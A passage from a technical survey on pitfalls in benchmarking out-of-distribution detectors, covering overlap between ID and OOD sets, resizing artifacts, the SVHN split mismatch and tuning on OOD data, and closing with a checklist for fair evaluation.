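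Pretrained classifiers do far better on the same two datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Fort reports an AUROC of 0.980 for the Mahalanobis score on a large vision transformer, compared with about 0.96 for people. But such networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which covers many of the same animals and vehicles, so the transformer's training data probably already included CIFAR-10's classes.

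### Known objects in the OOD set

A dataset collected for another purpose may contain objects that a detector should accept. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of 12 OOD datasets used with ImageNet, checking for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the sampled Places images.

Some of the overlap is visible from the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest depends on what happens to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or a plate beside a table knife, so comparing class lists isn't enough to remove those images.

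The overlap limits what even a perfect detector can achieve. Suppose a share $c$ of the OOD set shows ID objects, and the detector scores these images like any other ID images. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of them, so its FPR95 is $0.95c$. It ranks them as more OOD than ordinary ID images only half the time, so its AUROC is $1 - c/2$.

| OOD set | Share showing ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
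|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 0.70 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2% | 0.99 |

These limits are approximate. With a sample of 400 images, the larger shares have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. An image with an ID object in the background is also not a typical ID image, so a detector may flag it. MSP with ConvNeXtV2-B reached an AUROC of 0.821 on SSB-hard, above the 0.79 in the table.

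Even so, the limits make some earlier results look better. Mahalanobis++ accepted 46.9% of SSB-hard with the same network, which seems poor against a target of zero but quite good against the limit of 40%. A perfect detector would accept about 14% on average over the five near and far sets. The lowest average quoted from Müller and Hein's comparison was 17.7%, so there may be little room left for improvement on these sets.

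Overlap can also rank detectors wrongly, because a better classifier recognises more of the ID objects in the OOD images. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly and confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as a mistake because the image was labelled OOD. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, had low confidence and was credited with detecting an OOD input.

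They then removed the images with ID objects from their samples and retested the transformer. On Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi with 57.0% overlap, FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The uncleaned sets had therefore made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained ID objects.

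Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. They checked every image themselves and left out any that contained, or might have contained, an ID object. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, a screen showed the five that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. This may have made them better at catching objects that this transformer recognises.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. *NegRefine* (2025) instead uses 2,715 of the images that passed the original inspection as an OOD set.

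ImageNet-O can also mislead, because it includes only images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This makes it hard for confidence scores by construction, so a low AUROC for MSP on ImageNet-O is weak evidence of how MSP would do on new objects that were not chosen to defeat it.

The CIFAR pairs have some overlap too. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, and Tiny ImageNet includes several breeds of cat and dog. But overlap can't explain the poor results on CIFAR-100. Even if five of its 100 classes were really ID, a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of 0.975.

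### Traces of resizing

A model usually accepts images of only one size, so experimenters resize images of other sizes. Enlarging an image blurs it but shrinking does not, so if only one of the two datasets needs enlarging, a detector can separate them by blur without using their content.

Heng and colleagues measured the effect of uneven resizing with a diffusion model that takes 64 × 64 pixel images. In the uneven version, they enlarged CIFAR-10 from 32 × 32 and shrank CelebA photographs to 64 × 64. In the matched version, they first shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets, so both had the same blur.

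| ID | OOD | AUROC, uneven resizing | AUROC, matched resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |

CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have the same original size, so the last row doesn't change. Uneven resizing affected seven pairs, and the detector seemed almost perfect on all of them. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it could not distinguish faces from animals and vehicles once the images were equally blurred.

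Other steps in preparing a dataset could leave similar traces. For example, the latent-noise test of Bomatter and colleagues is very sensitive to JPEG compression. If only one dataset in a pair has been JPEG-compressed, such a detector may respond to the compression instead of what the images show.

### Splits that differ within one dataset

The usual design assumes that a dataset's training and test splits come from the same source. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that this is false for SVHN. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which extracts features from two sets of images with a pretrained network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features and measures the distance between the Gaussians.

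The distance between two random sets of 10,000 SVHN training images was 3.3, but the distance between training and test images was 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

Density models trained on SVHN also gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images, although a model normally fits its training images slightly better. Classifiers did about equally well on either version of the split, which may be why nobody had noticed the mismatch. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler suspect that the test split covers only part of the range of the training images, but more densely, with a larger share of easy images.

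When SVHN is the ID dataset, its easy test images make likelihood look like a better OOD score than it is. They also make thresholds calibrated on training images less accurate. Bomatter and colleagues calibrated on a held-out 10% of SVHN's training split and tested on the official test split. Their false-alarm guarantee requires the calibration and test images to come from the same source, so it does not strictly apply to SVHN.

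The mismatch doesn't explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Heng and colleagues compared the training splits of both datasets under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and the negative log-likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.091.

A simple remedy is to pool the two SVHN splits, shuffle them and divide them again in the same proportions. When Xiao, Zenn and Bamler did this, both distances were 3.3.

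Scoring in-distribution images that the model trained on, as Serrà and colleagues did, causes a similar error even when the splits match. The size of the error depends on the model. PixelCNN++ gave unseen CIFAR-10 images almost the same scores as its training images (AUROC 0.514), but Glow did not.

### Swapping ID and OOD

Testing a dataset pair in only one direction can mislead. Heng and colleagues found that a diffusion model's negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.990 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, so the second test alone would make likelihood look like an excellent score.

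More sophisticated detectors also work better in one direction than the other. LMD, from the same comparison, masks part of an image and uses a diffusion model to repaint it. It reached 0.989 with faces as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, but 0.557 with the two swapped, perhaps because a model trained on varied photographs can repaint a face about as well as it repaints a dog.

Running both directions also helps check whether a score ranks all images in the same order whichever dataset the model trained on. If it does, its two AUROCs add up to 1. For the complexity-corrected score, Heng and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.080 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 0.972 and 0.028 on CelebA and SVHN, and 0.516 and 0.485 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. All three sums are 1.00 to two decimals.

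In this experiment, the training data had no visible effect on the ranking. Flagging the images with the shortest compressed files, without using the model, would give almost exactly the same AUROC as the reported 0.921, since Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.077 for compressed length. Anyone who saw only the 0.921 would have mistaken it for a success. The complexity term probably outweighed the likelihood, perhaps because their units didn't match. The flow-matching results described earlier don't have this problem, as their sum for the same pair is 1.51.

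### Choices made with the OOD data

If experimenters tune a detector's settings on the OOD test set, their results measure how well it detects OOD data they already know. ODIN's early results came from this kind of tuning, and it fell behind MSP on near-OOD data once researchers tuned it on other images.

Part of the inflation is due to chance. Suppose 21 settings are equally good, but random variation gives each AUROC a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the 21 will look 0.019 better than it is, on average. The rest of the inflation, which can be much larger, comes from fitting the detector to one kind of OOD data. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, changing only the number of steps along the diffusion path raised DiffPath's AUROC from 0.853 to 0.955.

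The choice of model can leak even more information about the OOD data. DiffPath doesn't need a diffusion model trained on the ID data, so Heng and colleagues tried models trained on several datasets. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.484 with a model trained on CIFAR-10, 0.482 with one trained on SVHN and 0.897 with one trained on CelebA, the OOD dataset itself. The CelebA model also gave the best average over all pairs, 0.931, which is the figure they compare with other methods. That average partly measures how well DiffPath works when its model was trained on the OOD data.

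### The kind of shift decides which score wins

The clearest demonstration comes from text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of an input into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on its label, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. In a film review, words of praise are semantic if the task is to tell good reviews from bad ones, and words about films are background. If the two kinds of feature are independent, the density and the class probabilities are

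$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(\phi_s \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

The class probabilities do not depend on the background, so even a perfect classifier would be equally confident about a film review and a book review that use the same words of praise, whereas a density would change with the subject. However, when only the semantic features change, variation in the background adds noise to the density but not to the classifier's confidence.

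To test this, they trained RoBERTa as a classifier and used its MSP. For the density, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Averaging keeps long texts from getting high scores just for being long. The table shows AUROCs for seven of their 14 pairs, and how much the classifier's accuracy changed on the OOD texts.

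| ID | OOD | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 topics | News, 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
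| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

MSP won both tests with new classes, and perplexity won 11 of the 12 with a new background. The exception is the last row.

The result for background shift is well supported, but the one for new classes rests on only two dataset pairs. In each pair, the ID and OOD texts come from the same collection, so perplexity had little difference in style to detect. The models are also very small by current standards, with 110 and 117 million parameters, though Arora and colleagues also tried versions about three times as large. Model size doesn't affect the cancellation in the formula, but it may affect how well a model approximates these probabilities.

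Correcting the likelihood can make it better at detecting new classes. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) adapted Ren and colleagues' background-model ratio to sentences, in this case requests to a digital assistant, by replacing words at random. The ratio matched or beat classifier-based scores on all their datasets.

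One paper used two kinds of OOD text. The first was the usual kind, made by removing some classes of request from the training data. For the second, people wrote about 4,600 sensible sentences that fitted none of the known classes, such as "fix a pot of coffee", and two other people checked each one. The new sentences were harder to detect than the held-out classes. They are also closer to what users might type, but different people wrote the ID sentences, so a difference in style could have helped the likelihoods separate the two sets.

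Likelihood scores are unreliable on simple text, as they are on simple images. Arora and colleagues found that repeating phrases raises the probability a language model assigns to a text so much that out-of-distribution text easily passes as in-distribution.

### Whether to flag covariate shift

These results don't settle whether a detector should flag the IMDB film reviews at all. Similarly, a high AUROC on CIFAR-10-C is a success if the detector should flag corrupted images and a fault if it shouldn't.

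Most people who work on classifiers want images of known classes accepted even when they differ from the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an OOD image as one that contains no object from a known class. In full-spectrum tests, Dai and colleagues add three covariate-shifted sets to the ID images: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), artificially damaged ones (ImageNet-C), and sketches, paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R). With a vision transformer, this lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 0.820 to 0.675. The AUROC of their own method, which is based on which objects appear together, fell from 0.860 to 0.732. By this standard, current detectors wrongly reject many images of known classes.

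By contrast, Bomatter and colleagues count every damaged CIFAR-10 photograph as OOD. This is natural for a density model, which doesn't predict labels, and sensible if the aim is to notice a failing camera. There is also a case for counting shifted images as OOD when the model is a classifier. In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.0% on ordinary images, 86.5% on ImageNet-V2, 76.2% on ImageNet-C and 44.8% on ImageNet-R, which includes sketches and paintings. A detector scores better on the full-spectrum test if it accepts the ImageNet-R images, even though the classifier gets more than half of them wrong.

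Whether a classifier should flag shifted inputs depends on how well it does on them. The model trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on business reviews than on its own film reviews, so flagging them would only throw away good answers. The one trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE, and its users would want a warning. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the model to the new domain instead of detecting it, which is the better long-term answer where labelled data are available. Until then, a test should report covariate-shifted inputs as a separate group, with the classifier's accuracy on them, because counting them all as ID or all as OOD hides this difference.

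### A procedure for a fair test

Most of these faults are cheap to avoid:

1. Decide which changes should count as OOD before computing any scores.
2. Choose several pairs. Include near-OOD and far-OOD data, and OOD images both simpler and more complex than the ID images. Add noise, single-colour images and negatives.
3. Run every pair in both directions, and add up the two AUROCs. A sum close to 1 means that the training data hardly affect the ranking.
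4. Shrink all images to the smallest original size. If the model needs larger ones, enlarge both datasets in the same way afterwards. Use the same file format throughout.
5. Look at the OOD images and remove those that show ID objects. If there are too many to check, inspect a few hundred and report the share.
6. Shuffle each dataset before splitting it, and use separate ID images for training, for setting the threshold and for testing.
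7. Choose settings with OOD data of a different kind from the test data, or with none. State what any pretrained model has trained on.
8. Compute MSP on the same classifier if there is one, and repeat the training several times. A confidence interval from resampling the test images doesn't include the variation between training runs.
9. Report every pair separately. DiffPath's average of 0.850 with an ImageNet model includes the 0.502 on faces.
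10. Give FPR95 beside AUROC, and say which class is positive. On NINCO, with the same vision transformer, Dai and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.792 for energy and 0.793 for NECO, a score based on the main directions of the features. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, energy let through 67.4% of the OOD images and NECO 83.0%.
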